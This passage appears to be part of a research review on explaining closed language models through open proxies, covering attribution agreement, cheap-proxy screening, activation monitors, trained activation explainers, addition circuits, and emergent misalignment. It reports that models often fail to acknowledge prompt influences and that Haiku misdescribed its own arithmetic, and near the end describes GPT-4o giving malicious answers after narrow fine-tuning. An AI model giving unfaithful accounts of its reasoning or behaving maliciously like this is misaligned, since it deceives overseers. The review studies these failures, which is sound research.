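The near-zero figures make the failure look worse than it was. Attention is never negative, but an attribution can be, so attention could not have predicted the direction of a sentence's effect. When the researchers ignored the sign, average attention explained 20% of the variance in the size of the effect. Among passage sentences, it explained about 10% after they controlled for sentence length.

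The distance that deleting a sentence moves the proxy's representation was a better predictor. Among passage sentences, it explained 43% of the variance in the size of another model's attributions, or 40% after the same control. This is the study's strongest evidence that an open model's internals carry information about a closed one, although the distance indicates only how much a sentence matters, not which answer it favours.

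Agreement on distance itself is partly an artefact of the prompt's layout. Deleting an instruction sentence moves every model's representation far but usually changes the answer very little. Shuffling distances among sentences with the same role and position still left an $r^2$ of 0.681, compared with 0.843 before the shuffle. For passage sentences, the original $r^2$ was lower, at 0.599, but shuffling removed almost all of it, so layout explains little of that agreement.

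Unlike in the two-dimensional example, low agreement on alignment does not quite explain the disagreement about attributions. For passage sentences in open models, agreement on attributions was 0.394, well above the 0.137 for alignment. This is probably because a few sentences with large effects dominate the correlation between attributions, whereas the correlation between cosines weights every sentence equally, including the many whose deletion has little effect.

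All of this concerns the last layer. Chlenski and colleagues also applied the readout direction $v$ to the intermediate layers of the five open models. Agreement on attributions stayed below about 0.08 for the first half of the network, then rose to 0.40 at the end, where random directions gave 0.11. We can therefore learn little about the early and middle layers from an API test. Models might agree or disagree there along directions unrelated to "true" and "false".

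Chlenski and colleagues also left tests of steering directions, SAE features and circuits to future work. Cross-level fidelity would suit steering directions and SAE features. A researcher could record how much each deletion changes a feature in the proxy and correlate those changes with the closed model's attributions. A high correlation would show that the feature tracks something the target responds to, though the target might represent it very differently.

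### When Qwen explains GPT-4o

Dataset averages hide large differences between prompts. Chlenski and colleagues looked for a way to tell in advance which of a proxy's explanations to trust. They used Qwen 2.5-14B as the proxy and GPT-4o as the target.

The researchers defined a sentence's support as its attribution in the direction of the model's own answer, $a_i\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\ell)$. A prompt has high support if at least one passage sentence does, meaning the answer depends heavily on that sentence. Computing support requires only the proxy. They then checked how often the same passage sentence was the most influential for both Qwen and GPT-4o.

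| | Top third of prompts by Qwen's support | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Same most influential sentence | 82% | 47% |
| $r^2$ between attributions | 0.57 | 0.14 |

On the high-support prompts, guessing would have matched GPT-4o 29% of the time. Picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have matched it 63% of the time, so some of the agreement can be reached without a model. The pattern held for the other five hosted targets, which Qwen matched 76% to 86% of the time on high-support prompts and 43% to 53% of the time on the rest. Llama 3.1-8B was almost as good a proxy as Qwen. Hosted models matched each other about as often as Qwen matched them, so a second closed model would have been no better as a proxy.

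Qwen's confidence did not work as an alternative way to predict when its top sentence would match those of the hosted models. They matched 57% of the time on the third of prompts where Qwen was most confident, against 61% on the rest. A model can be confident in an answer without relying on any one sentence.

The method has a serious gap in its coverage of "false" answers. The proxy answered "true" to more than four-fifths of the high-support prompts. A passage usually states a true answer in one sentence, but a false answer often depends on what the passage leaves out, which deleting sentences cannot reveal. Among prompts that Qwen answered with "false", the match was only 53% to 68% even when support was high.

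The proxy also explains the target's mistakes less well when it doesn't make the same ones. When a hosted model was wrong, its top sentence matched Qwen's on 66% to 80% of high-support prompts if Qwen gave the same wrong answer, but on only 40% to 49% if Qwen was right. This matters because researchers often want explanations for a model's errors more than for its successes.

### Screening a cheap proxy before using it

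Anyone who can measure a closed model's attributions to validate a proxy could use those attributions directly. The main reason to use the proxy's attributions instead is that they cost less, and a separate line of work treats proxies purely as a way to save money.

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Budget-Friendly Model-Agnostic Explanation Generation for Large Language Models*, proposed using cheap models to explain expensive ones. The version published as *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers twelve models and describes in full how to screen a proxy before using it. It uses two standard methods, LIME and Kernel SHAP. Both remove random combinations of words from an input to make many altered copies, record the model's prediction for each, and fit a simple linear model whose weights serve as the attributions. The methods differ mainly in how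 heavily they count each copy in the fit.

With 1,000 altered copies per input, explaining 50 inputs takes 50,000 queries, which cost more than $100 with GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues generate the explanation from a cheap model instead, after two checks. The first takes place once for each task:

1. Draw an input on which the cheap and expensive models give the same answer.
2. Generate one explanation from each model, and measure how often each explanation predicts the expensive model's label on altered copies of the input. Call these shares $q_{\text{proxy}}$ and $q_{\text{own}}$.
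3. Compute $d=q_{\text{proxy}}-0.9\,q_{\text{own}}$, which is positive if the proxy's explanation is at least 90% as accurate as the target's own.
4. Repeat, and after each new input compute a 95% confidence interval for the average of $d$. Accept the proxy if the whole interval is above zero, and reject it if the whole interval is below zero.
5. If the result is still undecided after 50 inputs, reject the proxy.

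Suppose the target's own explanations are right 92% of the time and the proxy's are right 86% of the time. The average of $d$ is then $0.86-0.828=0.032$. If $d$ has a standard deviation of 0.1, the interval after 25 inputs is 0.032 ± 0.041, which includes zero. After 50 inputs it is 0.032 ± 0.028, which excludes zero, so the proxy passes.

The second check compares the two models' answers on every new input. If they differ, the user pays for an explanation from the expensive model. This check can matter a lot for weak proxies. On multiple-choice questions, explanations from the smallest Qwen were 64% as accurate as GPT-4o's own across all questions and 83% as accurate where the two models agreed.

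Checking the interval after every input gives a poor proxy more chances to pass by luck, so the true error rate could be higher than the nominal rate. In practice, 98.9% of the proxies that passed met the 90% standard on the full task. For GPT-4o, the procedure cost 9.5% as much as generating every explanation directly, including screening and the inputs on which the models disagreed.

These results can't be compared directly with an attribution fidelity of 0.451, because Liu and colleagues test whether an explanation predicts the target's label, which is a coarse outcome. If GPT-4o called 85% of the altered copies of a review positive, an explanation that always predicted "positive" would be 85% accurate without identifying any important words. The smallest Qwen may illustrate the reverse case. As a proxy for GPT-4o on film reviews, it was 26% accurate, well below the 50% expected from guessing,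 possibly because removing words tips the small model towards one label and GPT-4o towards the other.

Practical tests are more informative. Liu and colleagues used Kernel SHAP to decide which worked examples to remove from GPT-4o's prompts while keeping at least 90% of its accuracy. Averaged over eight tasks, they could remove 55% of the examples using a proxy's explanations, 60% using GPT-4o's own, and 46% at random. The proxy's explanations provided about two-thirds of the improvement over random removal that GPT-4o's own explanations did. In a second test, they removed examples that someone might have planted to mislead the model, and the proxy's explanations restored GPT-4o's accuracy almost as well as GPT-4o's own explanations did.

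None of this requires the two models to be similar internally. Such an explanation describes how the output changes as the input changes, and Liu and colleagues judge it by whether it predicts the target's behaviour near a given input. Of the five claims about a target, it supports a limited form of the first, that the models give the same outputs.

A proxy may not need to give the same answer as the target. *AttriBoT*, a set of shortcuts for computing attributions in long prompts, takes the response the target wrote and measures how much its probability under a smaller model falls when part of the prompt is removed. *AttriBoT* (2024) reports that attributions computed this way correlated highly with the target's own when both models came from the same family. This method would not have improved Qwen's explanations of GPT-4o's mistakes on BoolQ, because the log-odds already compare both answers.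 Scoring GPT-4o's answer instead of Qwen's would reverse the sign of every attribution but leave the most influential sentence the same.

For agents, which act by calling software tools, *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) found no consistent relation between how often a proxy reproduced an agent's action and how well it traced the action to its sources. Two small Granite models reproduced a Qwen agent's actions much less often than Qwen itself did, yet one attribution method ranked the correct sources higher when it used either Granite model than when it used Qwen. But the correct sources were the ones annotators had marked, not ones shown to have influenced the agent. A proxy could find them by understanding the text well, as a reader model could.

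### Closed models that return only text

The tests by Chlenski and colleagues depend on log-probabilities, which the Claude and GPT-5 families don't expose, so they provide no direct evidence about those models. Without log-probabilities, researchers can't compute a model's log-odds exactly, so they can't use this method to measure its attributions or test a proxy's internals against them.

Sampling the same answer many times is a partial substitute. In the two-dimensional example, the deletion lowered model A's log-odds from 5 to 1, which raised the share of "false" answers from 0.7% to 27%. A hundred samples would make this obvious. In model B, the log-odds rose from 5 to 8 and the share fell from 0.7% to 0.03%. Measuring that drop would take thousands of samples. At log-odds of 10, a model answers "false" about once in 22,000 attempts, and GPT-4.1's log-odds on BoolQ were sometimes above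 30. Sampling therefore works only when the model is unsure or a deletion makes it unsure.

Even APIs that return log-probabilities omit some of them. The hosted models in the study returned them for only the 19 most likely tokens, and when a model was nearly certain of one answer, the other was sometimes missing from the list. Chlenski and colleagues left such cases out of their BoolQ results. When they instead filled each gap with a value just beyond the model's most extreme one, the median attribution fidelity between open and closed models fell from 0.404 to 0.165. They consider the lower figure an artefact, which seems right, because the filled-in values were huge regardless of the sentence's real effect. But the 0.404 excludes the prompts on which closed models were most certain.

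Results can also go out of date. Gemini gave identical outputs in five repeated runs, but its attributions correlated at only 0.925 with those from about two months earlier, presumably because the provider had changed the model or the serving setup.

The screening procedure needs less from the target, because the target's labels are enough to check a proxy's explanation. Liu and colleagues used log-probabilities to fit GPT-4o's own explanations for comparison, but labels would also work, with more noise. For free-text answers, they used a separate model to compare the meaning of the altered and original answers, which requires only text.

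Asking the model what influenced it is a poor alternative. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) measured by intervention whether a suggestion in the prompt had influenced a model's answer, and then whether the model acknowledged it. When the suggestion had influenced the answer, Claude Opus 5.5 acknowledged this in 10% of cases, GPT-6.1-sol in 17%, and GPT-5.5 in 55%. However, GPT-5.5 also credited the suggestion in 23% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference.

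## Using one model to read another's text or describe its activations

A reader is a proxy that processes text the target has already written, and it needs only that text from the target. Researchers train an explainer to describe another model's activations in words, so it needs access to those activations.

A model that reads another model's text can find claims that a source document does not support, but it reveals nothing about the model that wrote them beyond what the text shows. A model that describes another model's activations works best when it starts out as a copy of that model or a close relative of it. Researchers disagree about why, and some common tests do not establish that the describing model uses the activations at all.

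### Reading an answer against its source

The hallucination detector by Singh and colleagues runs a source document, a question and an answer through an open model in a single pass, then computes eighteen kinds of signal. Most describe that model's internal state, such as how much each attention head attends to the source, how widely that attention is spread, and how the size of the residual stream changes from layer to layer. A set of standard classifiers combines the signals into a probability that the answer contains invented content.

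The main test was RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and descriptions of data written by six generators: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2. Singh and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random faithful one. The best AUC for each of the seven readers was between 0.814 and 0.837. ReDeEP, an earlier method that examines the generator's internals, scored 0.733 or 0.746, depending on the version. This does not show that reading the text is better than examining the generator's internals, because ReDeEP combines only two scores, while the readers' classifiers learned from hundreds of numbers and more than 10,000 labelled RAGTruth examples.

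AUC fell to between 0.733 and 0.768 on LLM-AggreFact, a collection that Singh and colleagues had kept out of training. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on hallucinated and faithful answers, was 5.1 to 7.9 percentage points below that of MiniCheck-FT5, a dedicated fact-checking model. Singh and colleagues attribute the drop to document length, because they had cut the training documents to 1,200 characters and the new ones averaged about 3,000. Six to nine signals, depending on the reader, also reversed direction, so values typical of hallucinations in training became typical of faithful answers.

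It is also unclear how much of the detector's success comes from the reader's activations. One of the eighteen signals is the score of a separate hallucination classifier, and two others are the length of the answer relative to the source and the number of words the two share. The attention signals account for over 88% of the input importance in one of the detector's classifiers, but they also make up 85% to 96% of the inputs, because every head in every layer contributes a separate number.

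The results for individual generators are not informative. The processed data did not record which model wrote each answer, so Singh and colleagues formed artificial groups of 377 answers.

Although the detector uses the reader's activations, its score depends only on the text. If two generators write the same false sentence, one because it misread the source and the other because it relied on something memorised in training, the detector gives both the same score. Singh and colleagues treat hallucination as a mismatch between answer and source, so one detector can work for any generator, but it provides no evidence of what the generator represented when it wrote the answer.

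The reader's layers also cannot show where in the generator a hallucination arose. When two Llama models read the same summaries, source attention best separated hallucinated from faithful text 16% of the way through the 8-billion-parameter model and 64% of the way through the 3-billion-parameter one.

### How much the original activations add

A generator's activations might contain information about its behaviour that its text does not. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a monitor loses when it works from a later reading of the conversation.

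Oldfield and colleagues asked four models whether the writer of an online anecdote was in the wrong, after the user had hinted at an answer. Monitors had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. Each monitor was a small set of extra weights that became active only after the conversation ended, so it worked from states the model had already computed. They trained one monitor on the original states and others on states that the same model computed for an altered version of the conversation, but all had to predict the model's original behaviour.

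| What the prediction used (AUC) | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original states | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Same words, all in one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Same words, with an added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased anecdote | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Log-odds of the original answer, no monitor | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

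The original states improved AUC by at most 0.014 over the best altered version. Rereading the exact words therefore recovered nearly all the performance, while paraphrasing lowered AUC by 0.07 to 0.10. The log-odds alone also did well, which is useful because some closed models return them.

All the predictors did worse on anecdotes where paraphrasing changed whether the hint had mattered, and the original states often had a larger advantage on these anecdotes. For one model, the AUC of the log-odds was 0.275 lower on them than on the other anecdotes.

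In this experiment the reader was always the target itself, so a different model might recover less. Oldfield and colleagues describe a related comparison by Ashuach and colleagues, who used probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, either from that model's activations or from another model's. The two kinds of probe differed on questions that only one of the models answered correctly. On other questions, a probe can succeed by detecting how hard the question is, which affects both models.

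### Training a model to describe activations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained explainers to say what kind of text activates a given direction in a target model. Their main target was Llama-3.1-8B, and the training directions were its SAE features, for which descriptions already existed. Each training example works as follows:

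1. Take the feature's direction $v$ from layer $\ell$ of the target.
2. If necessary, multiply it by a matrix $\Pi_\ell$ that converts it to the length of the explainer's own vectors. There is a separate matrix for each layer of the target, and the explainer learns these matrices along with its other weights.
3. Insert the result into a prompt such as "What does … mean at layer 12?", at the point where the explainer would normally look up the vector for a word.
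4. Adjust the weights to make the known description $E$ more probable, by minimising

$$-\log p\left(E\mid \Pi_\ell v,\ \ell\right).$$

Li, Guo and colleagues initialized the matrices for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B with random values. For another version of the Llama-3.1-70B explainer, they pre-trained the matrices on ordinary web text to predict the explainer's activations from the target's. This is similar to how maps are fitted to transfer steering directions between models.

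They tested the explainers on new SAE features, on full activations, and on the difference between a model's activations for two similar sentences. GPT-4.1-mini rated how closely each feature description matched the existing one. Full activations and differences have no existing descriptions, so another model used the explainer's description to predict which tokens would activate the vector. Their score is the correlation between predicted and actual activation. All scores in the table are out of 100.

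| Explainer for Llama-3.1-8B | New features | Full activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random matrices | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained matrices | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

On new features, the other models' descriptions came fairly close to Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of itself. On full activations, which the explainers had not seen in training, Qwen and both versions of the larger Llama did worse than copying the description of the most similar training feature. An explainer from another family may therefore look reliable on the kind of vector it was trained on but fail on another kind.

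Descriptions were generally better when the explainer was more similar to the target. Li, Guo and colleagues measured this similarity by correlating the activations of the target's SAE features on the same tokens in both models. The correlation was 94% for Llama-3-8B, 54% for the 70-billion-parameter model with its pre-trained matrices, and 0.1% for Qwen.

The measure applies the target's directions to the explainer's activations, so it requires both models to use the same axes. If Qwen's representations were an exact rotation of Llama's, the two would contain the same information and have the same geometry, but this correlation could still be near zero. The figure for Qwen is therefore better evidence about shared coordinates than about shared content, and it does not show that Qwen represents text in a completely different way. The two versions of the 70-billion-parameter explainer support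 this reading, because they differed only in the initial alignment of the matrices, yet one scored 12.6 on full activations and the other 33.8.

### Whether a model has privileged access to itself

Li, Guo and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can learn to explain its own computations more accurately than another model can. Barez and colleagues list this among the field's core hypotheses. If it holds, an external explainer has a disadvantage that even a more capable one may not overcome.

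The feature descriptions are weak evidence that a model explains its own features better than other models do. Llama-3-8B explained Llama-3.1-8B's features as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. When the target was Gemma-2-9B, its instruction-tuned version scored 57 out of 100, Gemma-2-9B itself scored 43, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.

Shared coordinates could account for part of the advantage. A model that explains itself receives vectors in a space it already uses, while another model must also learn to translate them. This would fit the finding that pre-training the larger Llama's matrices improved its descriptions. It would also fit the difference in how quickly the explainers learned. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 89% of its final score on full activations, while Qwen reached 46%.

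Coordinates cannot fully explain a model's advantage in explaining itself, however, because Li, Guo and colleagues also found this advantage when the explainer received no vectors. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint and trained explainers to predict what it would answer without the hint. Qwen3-8B predicted its own result exactly in 83.4% of cases, while Llama-3.1-8B predicted Qwen's result exactly in 58.1% after the same training. When Llama was the target, Llama was right in 63.8% of cases and Qwen in 56.7%.

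In another task, they replaced some of the target's activations on a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" with activations from a sentence about Rome. The explainer received the inserted activation and had to predict the target's new answer. Qwen predicted its own answer correctly in 64.0% of cases, and Llama predicted Qwen's answer correctly in 54.1%. But Qwen still scored 59.9% when it learned the task without the activation, so most of its advantage over Llama did not come from reading the activation.

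The explainer may have an advantage simply because it starts out as a copy of the target. To predict how the target would answer without a hint, it can work out how it would answer the question itself, while another model would often answer differently. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) makes a similar point about an earlier experiment by Binder and colleagues, in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did. A model could do this by simulating its own computation, without representing anything about its internal states.

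Self-explanations also appear to follow a model's current behaviour. Training a model to explain itself changes the model, so explanations of the original can become outdated. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained this way explained its own current behaviour better than a second model did. The second model's explanations matched the first model's behaviour 78.5% of the time, no better than the first model's explanations had matched the original's behaviour, so the first model's behaviour had not simply become easier to explain.

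#### Explanations in ordinary text

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, compared explanations without using any activations, which allowed them to include closed models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model made a yes-or-no judgement, for example about whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. Another model then predicted how the first would judge a similar case, with and without seeing the explanation. If its accuracy was $A_0$ without the explanation and $A_1$ with it, the value of the explanation was

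$$\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}.$$

For example, raising accuracy from 75% to 83% eliminates 8 of the 25 percentage points of error, a value of 32%.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, and used predictors from outside both families.

| Family of the model making the judgement | Value of its own explanations | Value of another family's explanations |
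|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. But the replacements provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, even though the models that wrote them were explaining their own answers and had no information about the other model beyond agreeing with it on that case. Much of a useful explanation may therefore consist of reasons that any capable model would give. Some of the self-explanations' advantage could come from a model's access to its own written reasoning, although the Gemma models had an advantage without such reasoning.

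#### A comparison with equal training

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave the target and another model the same evidence about the target's behaviour, to separate privileged access from ordinary knowledge about a model. Their automated procedure finds surprising responses and edits the prompt to test what causes them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a random number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the procedure renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only one of 30.

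Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict whether such an edit would change a given behaviour. They trained each model on 23,944 examples about itself and, separately, on the same number about the other model. On held-out examples, each model predicted changes in the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted changes in its own.

Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why this differs from the result for hints, which involved nearly the same pair of models. The effect could be fragile, or it might take more training to appear with their more varied examples. The tasks also differ in how easily a model can simulate itself. Removing a hint from a multiple-choice question affects only a one-letter answer, whereas many of the edits affect long responses that vary each time. A model that must answer "yes" or "no" immediately may have no practical way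 to work out what it would have written.

A researcher with enough examples of a target's behaviour may therefore be able to train another model to predict that behaviour equally well. This requires only the target's outputs, but it shows no more about the target's representations than those outputs do.

### Tests that require no activations

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines two methods for describing activations. Patchscopes inserts the activation of a single token into a model without training it further. Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about the activations of a whole text. Earlier studies tested both with factual questions, such as asking for a country's currency when the activations came from text about that country.

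Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues asked the same questions of a model that received the original text instead of the activations. With Llama-3.1-8B in every role, average accuracy was 64% from text alone, 64% with LIT and 38% with Patchscopes. With Ministral-8B, the figures were 68%, 61% and 27%. High accuracy on these questions is therefore not evidence that a description reveals anything about the target beyond what the text reveals.

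The explainer might work by recovering the text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained one model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations and another to answer from the reconstruction. Together, the two models named the correct currency 79% of the time, the same as LIT.

Models mostly failed to describe the activations of models from other families. A Llama explainer using LIT correctly answered 41% to 84% of the questions about Llama's activations, depending on the subject. A Ministral explainer trained on Llama's activations answered at most 20% correctly, although Ministral could answer most of the same questions from the text.

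To test whether the descriptions contain the target's knowledge or the explainer's, the researchers taught target models facts about fictional people, including their countries and favourite foods, that the explainer had never seen. When the facts fitted associations with the people's names, LIT identified the country 72% of the time. Accuracy fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and to zero when they invented both names and facts. The explainer apparently guessed from the names.

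They then taught the explainer the invented facts too. Averaged over six kinds of fact, LIT was right 24% of the time when the target had been taught the facts and 27% when it had not. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so chance accounts for some of the correct ones. But the explainer's accuracy did not depend on whether the target had been taught the facts, as it should have if the descriptions reflected what the target had learned. The activations may have contained little of the relevant information, since linear probes on them did no better than LIT.

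Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel found a similar flaw in tests of self-report. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct receives sentences with labels based on its own activations and must predict the labels of new sentences. Linear probes predicted the labels as well as the model did, using only the initial word vectors from before the model processed the sentences. When the researchers based the labels on an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy dropped almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

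Karvonen and colleagues used a stricter test, in which descriptions had to improve on what a capable model could infer from the conversation alone. Claude Opus 4.8 read Gemma-3-27B's conversations and predicted which edits would change Gemma's behaviour, with an AUC of 0.814. Its AUC was between 0.808 and 0.812 when it also had access to an explainer that answers questions about activations, one that describes them freely, or a list of active SAE features with labels. With the free-form descriptions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's AUC fell from 0.793 to 0.654.

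Opus sometimes changed its predictions after consulting these tools, but the improvements and mistakes roughly cancelled out. The free descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only three of 479 edits that changed Gemma's behaviour.

The same kinds of tools have helped researchers investigate models fine-tuned to hide a word or an unusual habit. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such training leaves the activations with concepts that are not in the prompt. But in their own test, the causes of the behaviours were usually in the prompt, so a model reading the conversation could find them too.

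## Where the target's own internals were examined too

Anthropic has published studies of the internal states of its closed model Claude 3.5 Haiku, and OpenAI has done the same for GPT-4o. Other researchers have studied two of the same behaviours in open models, two-digit addition and broad misbehaviour after narrow training, so we can compare what a proxy would have suggested with what the developer found in the target. The findings largely agree for both behaviours. The remaining differences are hard to interpret because the researchers mostly used different methods on different models. One of those methods, circuit tracing, also relies on an approximate copy of the target.

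### One sum under three accounts

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) first examined how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent the numbers from 0 to 99. The representations roughly form a helix, made up of a line that tracks the number's size and circles that the numbers go round once every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. They propose that the models add two numbers by adding their angles on each circle, as in the "clock" algorithm that some small networks use for modular addition.

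| Period of the circle | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | Angle of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | 180° |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | 0° |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | 180° |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 342° |

If all four circles count equally and a candidate answer's score is the sum of the cosines of its angular distances from these totals, then 95 scores 4, 85 scores 3.81 and 94 scores 1.12. The circles with short periods rule out 94, but only the circle with period 100 and the line separate 95 from 85.

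To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on one sum and replaced its representation of the first number with the helix for a different number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the new correct answer by 7.21. Inserting the different number's full representation raised the score by 8.34, and inserting the nine largest principal components, which use as many values as the helix, raised it by 6.13.

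Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, began instead with single neurons, in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough for nearly normal arithmetic performance. Of these, 91% followed a simple rule, such as activating when the first number is even or when the answer lies in a certain range. For 36 + 59, one neuron might favour answers from 80 to 99, another answers above 90, and a third answers ending in 5. Only 95 gets all three boosts, though no single neuron has computed the sum. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". When they disabled all the neurons that followed one rule, accuracy on the problems the rule applied to fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, a larger drop than on other problems.

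In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied the same sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their method finds features much like those of an SAE and estimates how much each one contributes to the others on a given prompt. They found three main routes. In one, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. The other two track the numbers' approximate size, one more precisely than the other, and together lead to a feature for sums near 92. Combining the three routes gives 95.

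The features that combine 6 and 9 work like entries in a memorised addition table. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, which kept the tens digit and ended in 8, as 9 + 9 would. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, Haiku answered 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest a last digit of 2.

Haiku's explanation of its arithmetic was a worse guide to its internals than the open models were. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Haiku how it had got 95. It described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but they found no such procedure in the circuit.

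### Whether the models differ or only the methods

Both studies of open models included GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. For those two, differences between models can't explain why one study found a helix and the other a bag of heuristics.

The two accounts may describe the same neurons in different terms. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a neuron's input in GPT-J is roughly a sum of cosines of the two numbers and their total, plus a linear term. Suppose that one neuron's input is

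$$\cos\frac{2\pi(s-92)}{100},$$

where $s$ is the sum, and that the neuron activates when this exceeds 0.9. It will then respond to sums from 85 to 99, so a researcher looking at neurons would record a rule for answers near 92. If the period is 10 and the peak is at 5, the same threshold gives a rule for answers ending in 5.

The descriptions still make different predictions. Under the cosine description, the first neuron would also respond to sums from 185 to 198, which a simple rule for answers near 92 would not predict. However, the linear term could suppress this second response. The cosine description is also incomplete. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with fitted curves, the model kept about three-quarters of the performance it had with the real inputs.

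Haiku fits both accounts fairly well. Ameisen and colleagues say that their findings broadly agree with the bag of heuristics, and they regard the helix as a complementary description that starts from representations instead of computational steps. The experiment in which Haiku answered 98 does not decide between the two, because we would expect the last digit to change and the tens digit to stay the same with either separate heuristics or separate circles. Some of Haiku's important features, such as one for numbers that start with 95, do not fit the cosine description.

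The agreement with Nikankin and colleagues is only partly independent. Ameisen and colleagues interpreted Haiku's features using the same kind of plot, which shows how strongly a feature responds to every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. They might have sorted the features differently if they hadn't known the earlier results. Still, the features came from an unsupervised method, and suppressing them changed the answers largely as expected.

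The study of Haiku also suggests an intermediate step that neither account of the open models describes. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how GPT-J turns the helices of two numbers into the helix of their sum. Ameisen and colleagues give a reason why a feature for an exact sum needs at least two steps. Before the threshold, a feature's input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, $f(a,b)=p(a)+q(b)$. It follows that

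$$f(1,4)+f(2,3)=f(1,3)+f(2,4).$$

If a feature activates for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive. The feature will also activate for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which do not equal 5. In Haiku, the addition-table features provide the missing step. GPT-J may have something similar, but these studies did not look for it with the same method.

Some differences between models are probably real. The helix of the sum affected Llama3.1-8B's answers less than those of the other two open models, a difference Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute to the design of its feedforward layers. They also note that Gemma-2-9B splits numbers into single digits, so it must have an additional procedure for combining them.

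Studies of bare sums also don't show where else a model uses the same features. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku's feature for 6 + 9 is active in astronomical tables and academic citations. For volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku predicts the year 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When they replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The studies of open models contain no comparable test, so they would not have led a researcher to expect Haiku to use the feature in these other contexts.

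### Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and in open models

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, looked for the cause in GPT-4o's activations:

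1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from the base model's middle layer.
2. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice or insecure code, then recorded how much each feature's average activation rose on 44 test questions.
3. They took the 1,000 features that had risen most and steered the original GPT-4o with each one.
4. They kept the ten that most increased misaligned answers while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent, and checked that steering against them made the fine-tuned models behave better.

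The strongest of the ten was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally dubious characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Its rise in activation perfectly separated the misaligned fine-tuned models from the others. Most of the other nine features related to sarcasm, satire or fiction.

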